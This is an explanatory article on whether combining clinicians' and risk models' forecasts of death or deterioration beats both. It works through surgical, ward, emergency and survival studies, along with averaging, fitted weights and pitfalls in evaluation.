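When the weaker estimate's errors are 20% larger than the better one's, a simple average still has 9% less error variance than the better estimate alone. When they are 50% larger, a simple average has 19% more variance than the better estimate alone, and even the ideal weights, 0.86 for the better estimate and 0.14 for the weaker, give only 4% less. When they are twice as large, including the weaker estimate brings no improvement at this correlation.

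Correlation makes the limits much tighter. When r is zero, a simple average beats the better of the two estimates as long as s₂ is less than 1.73 times s₁. The limit falls to 1.30 times when r is 0.5 and 1.11 times when r is 0.8. If a doctor's and a model's estimates are based on the same blood results, their errors are probably highly correlated, so the two would need to be almost equally accurate for a simple average to help.

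A hospital can check the condition by recording which patients died, even though it can't observe their true risk. Chance in who dies adds the same error to both forecasts, so it raises s₁² and the covariance by the same amount and leaves the comparison between them unchanged.

The simple average has an even more convenient check, which doesn't require unbiased forecasts. Its Brier score equals the mean of the two forecasters' Brier scores minus a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. Suppose a model scores 0.100 and the doctors 0.110. If their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, the average scores 0.105 − 0.010 = 0.095, which is better than either. If they typically differ by 10 points, it scores 0.1025, which is worse than the model alone. Averaging two forecasters of similar accuracy is therefore worthwhile because they disagree, and a hospital that trained its doctors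 to agree with the model would lose that benefit.

### Equal weights or fitted weights

A hospital could use its records to estimate how much weight to give each risk estimate, and the best weights can never do worse than equal ones. But economic forecasters have tried estimating weights for decades, with disappointing results, which Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the simple average has continued to beat more complicated methods in practice.

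The usual explanation is that the best weights are unknown and estimates of them contain errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with showing that if the best weights are close to equal, a simple average can beat weights estimated from data. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, an estimated weight can vary so much from sample to sample that it is often further from the best weight than equal weighting is. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead points to how the standard test for comparing forecasts behaves when researchers have estimated the weights. Both explanations could be right, but the formulas above show only the accuracy lost by estimating the weights.

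Fitting a single weight on n past patients adds roughly V/n to the variance of the combined forecast's error on new patients. When s₂ is 1.2, equal weights have a variance only 0.04 higher than the best weights. A fitted weight would do better than equal weights after about 22 patients if the hospital could measure each forecast's error directly, but it sees only whether patients die or survive. If the better member's forecasts are typically off by ten percentage points and the patients' risks are around 20%, chance contributes about sixteen times as much variance as that member's error, and the hospital needs about 430 patients before a fitted weight does better. If the weaker member's errors are only 5% larger than the better member's, it needs about 6,700. The closer the forecasters are in accuracy, the harder it is to find the best weights and the less the hospital gains from using them.

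These figures are for one weight. McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022), in *Chimeric forecasting*, tried to estimate many more weights from much less data. They pooled human and computational forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic in the United States. This task differs from prognosis, but the study directly compares equal and fitted weights. In six surveys, held monthly from January to June 2021, they asked members of two forecasting websites how many new cases and deaths the country would report in a week two or three weeks ahead. Sixty-eight people on one site and 323 on the other forecast these quantities, as did 46 computational models.

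Each forecast was a list of quantiles, such as the number of cases that the true count had a 10% chance of falling below. To pool the forecasts, the researchers averaged each quantile across forecasters, once with equal weights and once with the weights that would have scored best on the surveys so far. Each survey covered two quantities, so the weights for the last survey were based on at most ten known outcomes.

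Fitted weights gave no consistent advantage. McAndrew and colleagues found that, with one method of filling in missing forecasts, fitted weights improved the computational models' joint forecast of deaths, worsened the human crowd's and hardly changed the forecast that pooled both. Missing data may partly explain these mixed results. The average person had skipped 71% of the forecasts due by the deadline, compared with 34% for the average model, so the researchers often had to weight people using filled-in forecasts. They conclude that the choice between equal and fitted weights is still unclear. With so few outcomes, equal weights seem the safer default.

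The study also tested whether adding people to the models helped. For cases, the pooled forecast generally had a lower error than the models alone. The clearest improvement was statistically significant, but it came from the best of ten methods for filling in missing forecasts. An equally weighted pool that needed no filling in also did better, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). For deaths, adding people didn't help. Computational models can use reported cases as an early signal of deaths, and the researchers didn't know whether the human forecasters had done so.

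Correlated errors limited the benefit of pooling. In all six surveys, the crowd's and the models' central forecasts of cases erred in the same direction, so no average of the two could have been correct. Cases and deaths were falling for most of the period, so the results might differ in a growing epidemic.

### A fitted rule in surgery

*Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality* (Wong, Harris and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study to fit a combining rule to clinicians' forecasts in surgery. It covered 22,631 patients in 274 hospitals (245 in the United Kingdom, 21 in Australia and 8 in New Zealand). For one week in 2017, each country's hospitals recorded every adult having an operation that required at least one night's stay, apart from childbirth and a few other exclusions. An ethical waiver let them include patients without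 asking for consent, which avoided the usual bias towards patients who agree to take part. Within 30 days, 317 patients (1.4%) had died in hospital.

Before each operation, the surgical team estimated the patient's risk of dying within 30 days by choosing one of six categories: under 1%, 1–2.5%, 2.6–5%, 5.1–10%, 10.1–50%, or over 50%. The team also recorded how it had reached the estimate. Wong and colleagues then calculated three published risk scores for the same patients. The best was the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), which uses six facts known before surgery: the patient's age, cancer status and standard grade of general health, and the operation's urgency, severity and type.

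To compare clinicians with SORT, the researchers kept only the 17,845 patients whose teams had used no formal risk tool, of whom 188 died. They then used logistic regression to combine the team's risk category with SORT's predicted risk.

| Forecast | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.886 | 0.858–0.914 |
| SORT | 0.900 | 0.877–0.923 |
| Both combined | 0.920 | 0.899–0.940 |

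The clinicians and SORT did not differ significantly (p = 0.31). The combination beat both the clinicians (p < 0.001) and SORT (p = 0.021), so it achieved synergy on this measure. Because Wong and colleagues fitted and tested the rule on the same patients, they corrected its AUC by bootstrapping. They refitted the rule on 1,000 resampled versions of the data to estimate how much the AUC was inflated. The rule had only seven coefficients to estimate, which left less room for overfitting than in the epidemic study. But bootstrapping can't show how well the rule would work in other hospitals or in later years.

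The clinicians' AUC may understate what they knew, because six categories leave thousands of patients tied and AUC counts each tied pair as half right. Adding SORT can help by separating patients within a category, but the clinicians might have separated some of them too if they had given percentages.

Wong and colleagues also measured **net reclassification improvement**, which compares how many patients' forecasts move in the right direction (up for those who died, down for those who survived) with how many move in the wrong one. The combination scored 0.13 against the clinicians alone, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.20. Replacing the clinicians' forecasts with SORT's scored 0.07, which could have been due to chance. Most of the combination's gain came from correctly lowering the forecasts of patients who survived. Because the clinicians had overestimated risk, simply scaling their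 forecasts down would also have moved many survivors in the right direction, so the gain is weaker evidence that SORT added new information than it looks.

Decision curves are a better guide to whether a rule is useful in practice. They plot net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives, across the range of thresholds for calling a patient high risk. The combined rule had a higher net benefit than SORT alone at almost every threshold. The two other published scores had a negative net benefit above a threshold of about 10%, meaning that a hospital would have done better to treat nobody as high risk than to use either score.

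In the published rule, the log-odds of death are −6.403, plus 0.04028 for each percentage point of SORT risk, plus an amount that depends on the clinicians' category. For a patient whose SORT risk is 5%, the SORT term adds 0.20. If her clinicians choose the 5.1–10% category, that adds 3.074. The total is −3.13, which corresponds to a 4.2% risk of death. The table repeats the calculation for every category, and for a patient with a SORT risk of 20%.

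| Clinicians' estimate | Added to the log-odds | Combined risk if SORT gives 5% | Combined risk if SORT gives 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1–2.5% | 1.487 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2.6–5% | 2.365 | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 5.1–10% | 3.074 | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| 10.1–50% | 4.156 | 11.5% | 19.1% |
| Over 50% | 5.028 | 23.6% | 36.1% |

When the SORT risk is 5%, the combined risk ranges from 0.2% to 23.6% depending on the clinicians' answer. For a given clinicians' answer, quadrupling the SORT risk slightly less than doubles the combined risk. The combined risk therefore depends mostly on the clinicians' answer, even though SORT alone ranked patients at least as well as the clinicians did.

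This may be partly because the researchers entered SORT's risk into the formula in percentage points instead of log-odds. A rise from 0.4%, the median patient's SORT risk, to 4.4% therefore adds only 0.16 to the combined log-odds, even though SORT's own log-odds rise by 2.4. Most surgical patients are at the low end, where differences in SORT risk have little effect on the combined estimate. Entering SORT's risk as log-odds might give the tool more influence and rank patients better still.

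The table also includes results that averaging could not produce. When the clinicians choose 5.1–10% and SORT gives 5%, the combined risk is 4.2%, lower than both. Clinicians and SORT both overestimated risk in 2017, and the regression corrects for this when it combines their estimates. That correction is specific to the period. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) points out that SORT had drifted towards overestimating risk over the years. Its developers could recalibrate it, but if a hospital then entered the recalibrated SORT risk into the 2020 formula, it would correct part of the same error twice.

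Wong and colleagues mention several other limits. So few patients died that calling everyone low risk would nearly always have been right, although the clinicians and SORT still ranked patients well (AUCs of 0.85 and 0.88) in a higher-risk group of 12,985. A team that expected a patient to do badly may have arranged extra care and so prevented the death it forecast. All the hospitals were in rich countries. The clinicians' estimates were also not fully independent of SORT, because many teams reached them using the standard grade of general health, which is a clinician's judgement and one of SORT's six inputs.

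The combined rule's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.95 across surgical specialties. Its calibration was good in most specialties but poor in vascular surgery, which had only 674 patients.

### The surgical rule in other hospitals

The combined rule is now called SORT version 2, and its developers planned to make it available online. The original SORT has been tested in at least one large outside study. *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality* reports an AUC of 0.91 and good calibration in 17,965 patients at four Swedish hospitals. Outside tests of version 2 are much smaller.

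The most informative study comes from vascular surgery. In *Short-term risk prediction after major lower limb amputation*, Gwilym, Pallmann and colleagues (2022) studied 537 patients having a leg amputated because of arterial disease or diabetes. Before each operation, surgeons and anaesthetists forecast the patient's risk of death. About 10% of the patients died within 30 days. The figures below for surgeons and both versions of SORT are from the review *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025). The last column is the average forecast divided by the actual death rate, so 1 is ideal.

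| Forecast | AUC | Average forecast ÷ death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant surgeons | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| Trainee surgeons | 0.70 | 2.16 |
| SORT | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| SORT version 2 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Adding a clinician's estimate clearly improved SORT. Whether the combination beat the better of the two depends on the measure and on which clinicians it is compared with. Version 2 ranked patients slightly worse than the consultants did, and slightly better than all the surgeons and anaesthetists combined, who had an AUC of 0.758. With only about fifty deaths, differences this small could be due to chance. Version 2 was better calibrated than the clinicians and had a better Brier score (0.082). But forecasting 10% for every patient would have scored about 0.090, so even the best forecast was only modestly informative.

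A simple average might have corrected the overall level of risk about as well as version 2 did. The consultants' forecasts were 81% too high in total and SORT's were 45% too low. If both had covered the same patients, their average would have been about 18% too high, compared with 15% too low for version 2. Equal weights do well when the two sets of errors are in opposite directions, as they were here. Nobody could have predicted these opposite errors from the 2017 data, where the clinicians and SORT both overestimated risk.

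The other two tests provide little evidence about the value of the clinician's estimate. Karamolegkou, Fergadi and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2*, applied both versions to 212 patients who had surgery for pancreatic cancer at one Greek hospital. Both had an AUC of 0.98, which left little room for the clinician's estimate to help, and only seven patients died. The study was retrospective, and the data it lists from the hospital's database don't include a clinician's forecast, so it is unclear whether anyone made those forecasts before the outcomes were known.

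Prasad and Obidigbo (2025), in *Nottingham Hip Fracture Score Versus Surgical Outcome Risk Tool*, report an AUC of 0.66 for "SORT version 2.0" in 157 patients with hip fractures, ten of whom died. They list the original SORT's inputs, which don't include a clinician's estimate, so they appear to have tested SORT alone under the newer name.

Other researchers have built similar rules with different tools. Yang and colleagues found five studies, including the one on amputation, that tested combining surgeons' forecasts with a scoring tool.

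| Outcome forecast | Patients | Surgeons' AUC | Tool's AUC | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death after surgery for a torn aorta | 161 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Death after leg amputation | 537 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Complications of general or ear, nose and throat surgery | 216 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Complications of general, urological or vascular surgery | 1,013 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
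| Serious heart problems, forecast from written cases | 25 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Where a study separated consultants from trainees, the table gives the consultants' figures. Yang and colleagues calculate that the combinations beat surgeons by 0.07 on average and the tools by 0.04. Both averages overstate the benefit of combining, because in each study one of the two comparisons is with the weaker predictor. The combination's advantage over the better predictor ranged from −0.02 to 0.03. Wong and colleagues' gain of 0.02 over SORT is in that range and comes from far more patients than the other five studies put together.

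Even these small gains may be overstated, because in the study of 1,013 patients, the researchers tuned the combined model on the same patients they used to test it. The exception to the general pattern is the trainees' result in the study of 216 patients. Their forecasts were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.56, yet combining them with the tool gave 0.87, compared with 0.83 for the tool alone. A weak forecaster can add something if its errors differ enough from the tool's, but the confidence interval for the 0.87 runs from 0.77 to 0.97, so the trainees may have added nothing.

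Fitted weights can also go out of date when clinicians' forecasting ability changes. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which surgeons forecast complications, learned their patients' outcomes, and then forecast for a new set of patients. Their AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.90. A rule fitted before that feedback would have given the surgeons' forecasts too little weight afterwards. A hospital that starts telling its clinicians how their forecasts turned out should therefore expect to refit its weights.

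## Testing whether the combination beats both

In surgery, the largest study of a combined forecast found a gain in AUC of 0.02 over the better of the clinicians and the risk score. A careless test can show a gain that small even when the combination adds nothing. A hospital that wants to test its own combination can take six steps:

1. Choose the outcome, the measure of accuracy and the smallest gain worth having, and write them down before anyone sees the results.
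2. Collect the clinician's and the model's forecasts for the same patients at the same time, without showing the clinician the model's.
3. Recalibrate each forecast separately on one group of patients.
4. Fit the combining rule on that same group.
5. Apply the clinician's forecast, the model's forecast and the combination to a different group, preferably of later patients.
6. Compare the combination with each of the other two, patient by patient. It shows synergy only if it beats both.

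The measure should fit the decision that the forecast will guide. A ward team with time for ten extra checks a day needs to know how many deteriorations it would catch with ten flags. A palliative care team that offers a meeting to anyone above a 30% risk needs probabilities that are accurate around 30%. In a trial registration reproduced on the website Syfrah, researchers committed in advance to comparing intensive care clinicians with published models at forecasting circulatory failure within eight hours, using the difference in AUC for the same patients and time points. They would accept the clinicians as no worse than the models if the clinicians' AUC was lower by less than 0.025. That margin would be too wide for testing a combination, since it exceeds the whole gain from combining in surgery.

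Recalibration matters because a combining rule can correct a forecast as a side effect. If a model's risks are all half as high as they should be, a regression on both forecasts will roughly double them, and it will have a better Brier score than the model even if the clinicians were guessing. To avoid this, the hospital can recalibrate each forecast with its own regression, such as log-odds(p) = a + b × log-odds(m) for the model, and compare the combination with the recalibrated forecasts. Any advantage the combination still has must come from using two forecasts. Recalibrating doesn't change a forecast's AUC, as long as b is positive.

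The comparison has to be paired because all the forecasts do better on an easy group of patients and worse on a hard one. In the surgical study by Wong and colleagues, the paired test between the score and the combination gave p = 0.021, even though their confidence intervals overlapped. DeLong's test is the usual paired test for AUC. For other measures, the hospital can draw patients at random with replacement, calculate the difference in the measure between the two forecasts, and repeat this a thousand times to see how much the difference varies. If some patients have forecasts on several days, all of a patient's days should be drawn together.

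### Clinicians and a neural network in Toronto

Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023), in *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, followed much of this procedure on the general medicine wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They trained a neural network on demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results from 22,361 hospital stays between 2011 and 2018. They set its alert threshold so that about 30% of the stays it flagged in the training data ended in death or critical illness. Doctors and nurses had said there should be no more than two false alarms for every true one.

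From April to August 2019, a research assistant visited the wards on weekdays and asked clinicians which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The assistant collected 3,374 predictions from 23 attending physicians, 20 residents (doctors in training) and 129 nurses. The predictions covered 960 stays, 61 of which (6.4%) ended in death or included a transfer to intensive care. The hospital had no active early warning system, so the clinicians could not have seen a model's forecast.

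The model produced a new risk every six hours, and the researchers compared each clinician's prediction with the model's highest risk from the previous 48 hours. They used the highest because an early warning system alerts staff whenever a patient's risk crosses the threshold, so using only the latest risk would miss alerts from the day before. This gave the model about eight chances to flag a patient and the clinician only one, which raises the model's sensitivity but also its false alarms. The model's peak from the day before still counted even if the clinician could see that the patient had since recovered. Repeating the analysis with only the latest risk would have shown how much this affected the comparison.

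Many patients had several clinician predictions, so Verma and colleagues drew one at random for each stay, repeated the draw 500 times and reported the medians. The last column below multiplies the number of patients by these published median percentages, so it contains fractions of a patient.

| Clinician's forecast | Model's forecast | Patients | Died or went to intensive care | Number of events |
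|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 11 | 60.0% | 6.6 |
| Low | High | 23 | 34.8% | 8.0 |
| High | Low | 54 | 26.5% | 14.3 |
| Low | Low | 872 | 3.7% | 32.3 |

We can calculate from these four groups how well any rule based on the yes-or-no forecasts would have done. For example, the model flagged 11 + 23 = 34 patients, of whom 6.6 + 8.0 = 14.6 had an event. Its positive predictive value was 14.6/34, or 43%, and its sensitivity was 14.6/61.2, or 24%.

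| Rule | Patients flagged | Events caught | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 | AUC from yes/no forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 34 | 14.6 | 24% | 43% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Clinician | 65 | 20.9 | 34% | 32% | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Either-high | 88 | 28.9 | 47% | 33% | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Both-high | 11 | 6.6 | 11% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.55 |

The published figures differ slightly. Verma and colleagues give the either-high rule a sensitivity of 49%, which is 16 percentage points above the clinicians' and 24 above the model's, and the model an F1 of 0.32. Each published figure is a separate median over the 500 draws, so the figures don't have to be exactly consistent with one another.

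The gain in sensitivity proves little by itself, because the either-high rule flags every patient whom the clinician or the model flagged and so cannot catch fewer events than either alone. In the rule's favour, the model's 23 extra flags were correct slightly more often than the clinicians' own, so adding them caught eight more events without lowering the positive predictive value. Compared with the model alone, the rule caught twice as many events, but its positive predictive value was ten percentage points lower.

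The clinicians' and the model's forecasts matched for 92% of patients, mostly because both rated nearly everyone as low risk. At least one of them flagged 88 patients, but both flagged only 11 of these. (If their flags had been unrelated, both would have flagged about two.) More than half of the events, 32 of 61, happened to patients whom neither had flagged. Any rule for combining these yes-or-no forecasts would have missed those patients unless it flagged nearly everybody.

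The result also depends on which clinicians are included. The random draws mixed doctors' predictions with nurses', but the median F1 was 0.38 for residents, 0.37 for attending physicians and 0.27 for nurses. For a hospital that already relies on its residents, the relevant comparison is with them, and the combination's 0.39 is hardly better than their 0.38. But a combination that used only residents' predictions might also have scored above 0.39. The researchers warn that they did not design the study to compare professions.

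The 49% is for one randomly chosen moment in each stay. When Verma and colleagues assessed the model over whole stays, it flagged 60% of the patients who had an event, and 34% of its flags were right. The median time from its first flag to the event was 117 hours. The model alone caught a larger share of these patients over whole stays than the combination did at one moment, but clinicians who gave a forecast every day would also have more chances. We therefore can't tell from this study how much clinicians would add to a system in daily use.

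### Why the combination had a lower AUC than the model

In Verma and colleagues' study, the combination beat both the model and the clinicians on F1 but not on AUC. Its F1 was 0.39, compared with 0.32 for the model and 0.33 for the clinicians. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.77 for the model and 0.64 for the clinicians, so adding the clinicians seems to have made the model worse by that measure.

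The AUCs conflict with the F1 scores because the researchers calculated the model's AUC from its full range of risks, while the clinicians' and the combination's forecasts were only "high" or "low". When a patient who had an event and one who did not have the same forecast, AUC counts the pair as half right. With a yes-or-no forecast, most pairs are ties, and the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The either-high rule had a sensitivity of 47.3% and a specificity of 93.4%, which gives an AUC of 0.70.

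Reducing the model's forecasts to yes or no makes its AUC comparable with the clinicians'. The model's AUC then falls from 0.77 to about 0.61, because the 926 patients it left unflagged, including 47 of the 61 who had an event, are all tied. With its full range of scores, the model could still rank many of those 47 above healthier patients. When all three forecasts are yes or no, the AUCs are 0.61 for the model, 0.65 for the clinicians and 0.70 for the combination, which agrees with the F1 scores.

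A much larger study shows how much one extra category can matter. *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome, where a nurse had rated each patient as an emergency, urgent or non-urgent. The three categories had an AUC of 0.872 for death or intensive care within 24 hours. The paper's counts show that the same judgements would have had an AUC of only 0.78 if they had been recorded just as emergency or not, and 0.79 if recorded just as non-urgent or not.

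A clinician's yes-or-no forecasts can be compared with a model's risk scores using the model's ROC curve, which plots its sensitivity against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The clinician's forecasts of an outcome give a single point on the same plot. If the point lies above the curve, the clinician caught more events than the model would with the same number of false alarms. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) compared four clinicians with a model in this way. Each clinician forecast four outcomes from the records of 20 intensive care patients, giving 16 points. Nine were below the model's curve, five were about level with it and two were above it.

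Verma and colleagues give only one point on their model's curve and the area under it, but that is enough for a rough estimate if the curve has the usual smooth ("binormal") shape. With as many false alarms as the clinicians had, the model would have caught about 34% of events, the same as the clinicians. With the either-high rule's 59 false alarms, it would have caught about 24 events, compared with the rule's 29. The combination therefore probably beat the model in this sample, but the margin is small enough to be due to chance.

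A better test would keep the model's full range of predicted risks and add the clinician's yes or no by logistic regression. The resulting AUC could fairly be compared with 0.77. Among patients the model left unflagged, 26.5% of those flagged by a clinician had an event, compared with 3.7% of the others. This suggests that the clinicians had information that the model lacked. But some of those 54 patients may have had predicted risks just below the threshold, and the full range would already have ranked them high.

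### How many false alarms an extra catch is worth

Whether the Toronto combination beats both the clinicians and the model also depends on how a hospital weighs false alarms against missed events. Net benefit accounts for this by subtracting the weighted false alarms from the events caught. The table gives it as a number of patients out of 960.

| Rule | One event is worth 2 false alarms | One event is worth 9 false alarms |
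|---|---|---|
| Model | 4.9 | 12.4 |
| Clinician | −1.1 | 16.0 |
| Either-high | −0.6 | 22.3 |

If catching an event is worth nine false alarms, the combination is clearly best. If it is worth only two, the model alone is best and the combination is slightly worse than flagging nobody. The combination and the model break even at about 2.8 false alarms per event, because that is the rate among the 54 patients whom only a clinician flagged. The staff's limit of two false alarms per true one is therefore ambiguous. The either-high rule just about meets it as an average over all flags, but the clinicians' extra flags exceed it if it applies to each additional group of flags. Because a missed deterioration can do so much harm, many hospitals would probably accept three or four extra checks to catch one.

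These comparisons rest on few events. The eight events among the model's 23 extra flags are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 55%. Verma and colleagues give much narrower ranges around their medians, but those ranges reflect only which clinician's prediction was drawn each time and leave out the role of chance in which patients deteriorated. Four of the researchers co-invented a similar system that a start-up later acquired.

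An earlier study in Pittsburgh shows why the hospital has to choose the measure in advance. Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, asked interns at the end of the day shift for the percentage chance that each of their patients would deteriorate within 24 hours. At the same time, they recorded the rating from the Rothman Index, a commercial score that draws on vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. The study covered 1,874 patient-days. On 35 of them, the patient had an emergency team call or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The published counts give these results for "high risk" against everything else:

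| Rule | Patient-days flagged | Events caught | Positive predictive value | F1 | AUC from yes/no forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothman Index | 235 | 14 | 6.0% | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Interns | 222 | 13 | 5.9% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Either-high | 396 | 20 | 5.1% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Both-high | 61 | 7 | 11.5% | 0.15 | 0.59 |

The either-high rule beats both the interns and the index by AUC but loses to both by F1. The reverse is true of the both-high rule. Researchers who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore claim synergy for either rule. The either-high rule also raised many more false alarms for each extra event caught than it did in Toronto. Adding the interns' flags to the index's caught six more events but raised 155 more false alarms, or about 26 per event.

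Arnold and colleagues also combined the forecasts with logistic regression, keeping three levels of risk (low, medium and high) for each. They first adjusted each intern's percentages for that intern's average and spread, so that habitually pessimistic interns would not seem more worried than the others. The interns had an AUC of 0.70 and the index 0.73. The combination's AUC is 0.75 in the paper's abstract but 0.78 in its results, so the gain over the index was either 0.02 or 0.05. The paired test gave p = 0.016 against the interns and p = 0.050 against the index.

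This is only weak evidence of synergy. The paper reports no test of the regression on new patients, and the researchers had already chosen the index's cut-offs to rank these same patients as well as possible. Converting the interns' percentages into three levels may have hidden some of what they knew. The researchers had also planned a sample large enough to detect an AUC difference of 0.12, several times the gain one might expect from combining.

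### Comparisons since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Toronto test on ward patients. Research on ward models has mostly compared them with one another. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, tested six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. eCARTv5, a machine-learning model, did best with an AUC of 0.895, while NEWS, a simple score based mainly on vital signs, reached 0.831. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) tested the same model at 21 hospitals, also against other scores. Models this accurate make it harder for a combination to beat both the clinician and the model. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) argues that a score has to add to what is already clinically evident, which a comparison between scores can't test.

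Emergency departments provide more direct comparisons. In the Rome study, Bonadia and colleagues calculated five standard scores for the patients the nurses had assessed. The best score, ViEWS, had an AUC of 0.875, almost the same as the nurses' 0.872. But the nurses did better at the threshold that mattered most. Their "emergency" category caught 59.5% of events, and 16.7% of the patients in it had an event. When the ViEWS threshold was set to catch the same share of events, only 10.6% of the patients it flagged had one. The nurses had taken vital signs before choosing a category, so their judgement already drew on much of the information the scores use. Bonadia and colleagues did not report the accuracy of a combined forecast.

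In *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty and comparing to gestalt*, Candel and Veldhuis (2025) studied 774 patients who arrived by ambulance at two emergency departments in Amsterdam. Paramedics, nurses and doctors rated how ill each patient was on a four-point scale. The researchers refitted each score and each group's ratings to the outcome, a recalibration that a fair test needs. For critical illness within three days, the nurses' ratings had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the better of the two standard scores. The doctors' ratings reached 0.83, but 74.5% of them were missing and the researchers had to estimate them statistically, so that figure deserves little weight. This study did not test a combination of clinicians' ratings and scores either.

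Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York compared triage nurses' forecasts of hospital admission with those of a model trained on nearly two million emergency visits. DHInsights (2025) reports that adding the nurses' forecasts did not make the model more accurate. Admission depends partly on routine and bed space, so the result may not hold for predicting deterioration.

In *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, Burger, Pasquier and colleagues compared how well clinicians and published models forecast circulatory and respiratory failure. Their early results favour the models, and they conclude that the models can complement clinicians' judgement.

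### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A clinician who expects a patient to get worse usually does something about it, which can change the outcome that all these tests use to score the forecasts. Arnold and colleagues point out that if the interns' precautions worked, the interns would have looked less accurate, because each deterioration they prevented would count as a false alarm.

The distortion can be large. In Toronto, about 21 of the 65 patients whom the clinicians flagged had an event, a positive predictive value of 32%. The published counts don't show whether the clinicians' expectations affected that figure by changing the patients' care. If their concern led to extra care that prevented five more events, 26 of the 65 would have had an event without it, and the figure would have been 40%. If instead five of the patients died only because staff expected them to die and held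 back treatment, 16 would have had an event with full treatment, and the figure would have been 25%.

Clinicians' actions affect a model's score even when they don't see its forecasts. If a doctor prevents a deterioration that only the doctor expected, the doctor's forecast counts as a false alarm and the model's forecast of low risk counts as correct. If both expected it, both forecasts count as false alarms. Effective care therefore makes clinicians look worse relative to the model, and makes a combination look less useful than it is.

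When the outcome includes transfer to intensive care, the bias can favour the clinicians, because they help decide who is transferred. In Rome, the nurses beat all five scores at forecasting intensive care admission but did worse than four of them at forecasting death. Bonadia and colleagues suggest that triage decisions may influence later care, and that nurses look for patients intensive care could help, who are not always those most likely to die. In Amsterdam, the nurses' AUC fell from 0.84 for critical illness within three days to 0.67 for death within 28 days, while the International Early Warning Score stayed at about 0.65. Candel and Veldhuis think the clinicians may have been anticipating intensive care admission more than judging how ill the patients were. The longer horizon probably also explains some of the fall in the nurses' AUC.

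In the Toronto results, the pattern was reversed. The model was better at forecasting intensive care admission, and the doctors were better at forecasting death. Among patients whom only a clinician flagged, 19.6% died and 7.8% went to intensive care. Among those whom only the model flagged, about 20% died and about 20% went to intensive care. One possible reason is that doctors know which patients have chosen comfort over intensive care, and these patients are likely to die but unlikely to be transferred. The combined outcome of death or intensive care admission hides this difference, and part of the combination's apparent advantage may come from clinicians and the model forecasting different events.

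Researchers can reduce these distortions but not remove them. They can report deaths and transfers separately, and record limits on treatment before collecting the forecasts. Arnold and colleagues excluded patients who were receiving only comfort care, because nobody would have called the emergency team for them. Verma and colleagues removed the last six hours before each event from the training data so that the model could not learn to forecast a death from the withdrawal of a ventilator. The data still included decisions made earlier in the stay.

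The same problem returns when a hospital refits the weights after it has started using the combined forecast. If staff act on the model's alerts and prevent some deteriorations, the new data will include many patients who had high forecasts but did not deteriorate. The regression will then give the model less weight because its alerts worked. To avoid this, the hospital needs a record of what staff did after each alert, or a randomly chosen group of patients whose alerts were not shown to staff.

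## What studies of survival and readmission found

Any single decision by a doctor has less influence on survival over months or readmission within 30 days than on transfer to intensive care, so survival and readmission give a somewhat cleaner test of a combined forecast. Researchers have combined clinicians' and models' forecasts of survival since at least 1995, but only a few studies report enough figures to judge whether the combination beat both the clinicians and the model.

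### Survival

An early, large example is SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments), which followed seriously ill adults in five American academic hospitals. In *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995) used data on 4,301 patients to build a formula for the chance of surviving 180 days. Its inputs were diagnosis, age, time already spent in hospital, cancer status, neurological function and 11 physiological measurements from the third day of the study. The researchers then applied the formula to 4,028 later patients and interviewed those patients' physicians for their own forecasts, also on the third day.

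The formula and the physicians ranked patients equally well, each with an AUC of 0.78, and the formula was slightly better calibrated. Combining their predictions raised the AUC to 0.82. The combination was also better at identifying patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die, and those forecasts are the most likely to change a plan.

The formula's 0.78 comes from patients whose data were not used to build it. If Knaus and colleagues fitted the weights for combining to the same 4,028 patients, the 0.82 is too high, but only by a tiny amount, because there were so many patients and so few weights. SUPPORT is therefore the strongest evidence of synergy in predicting survival over months.

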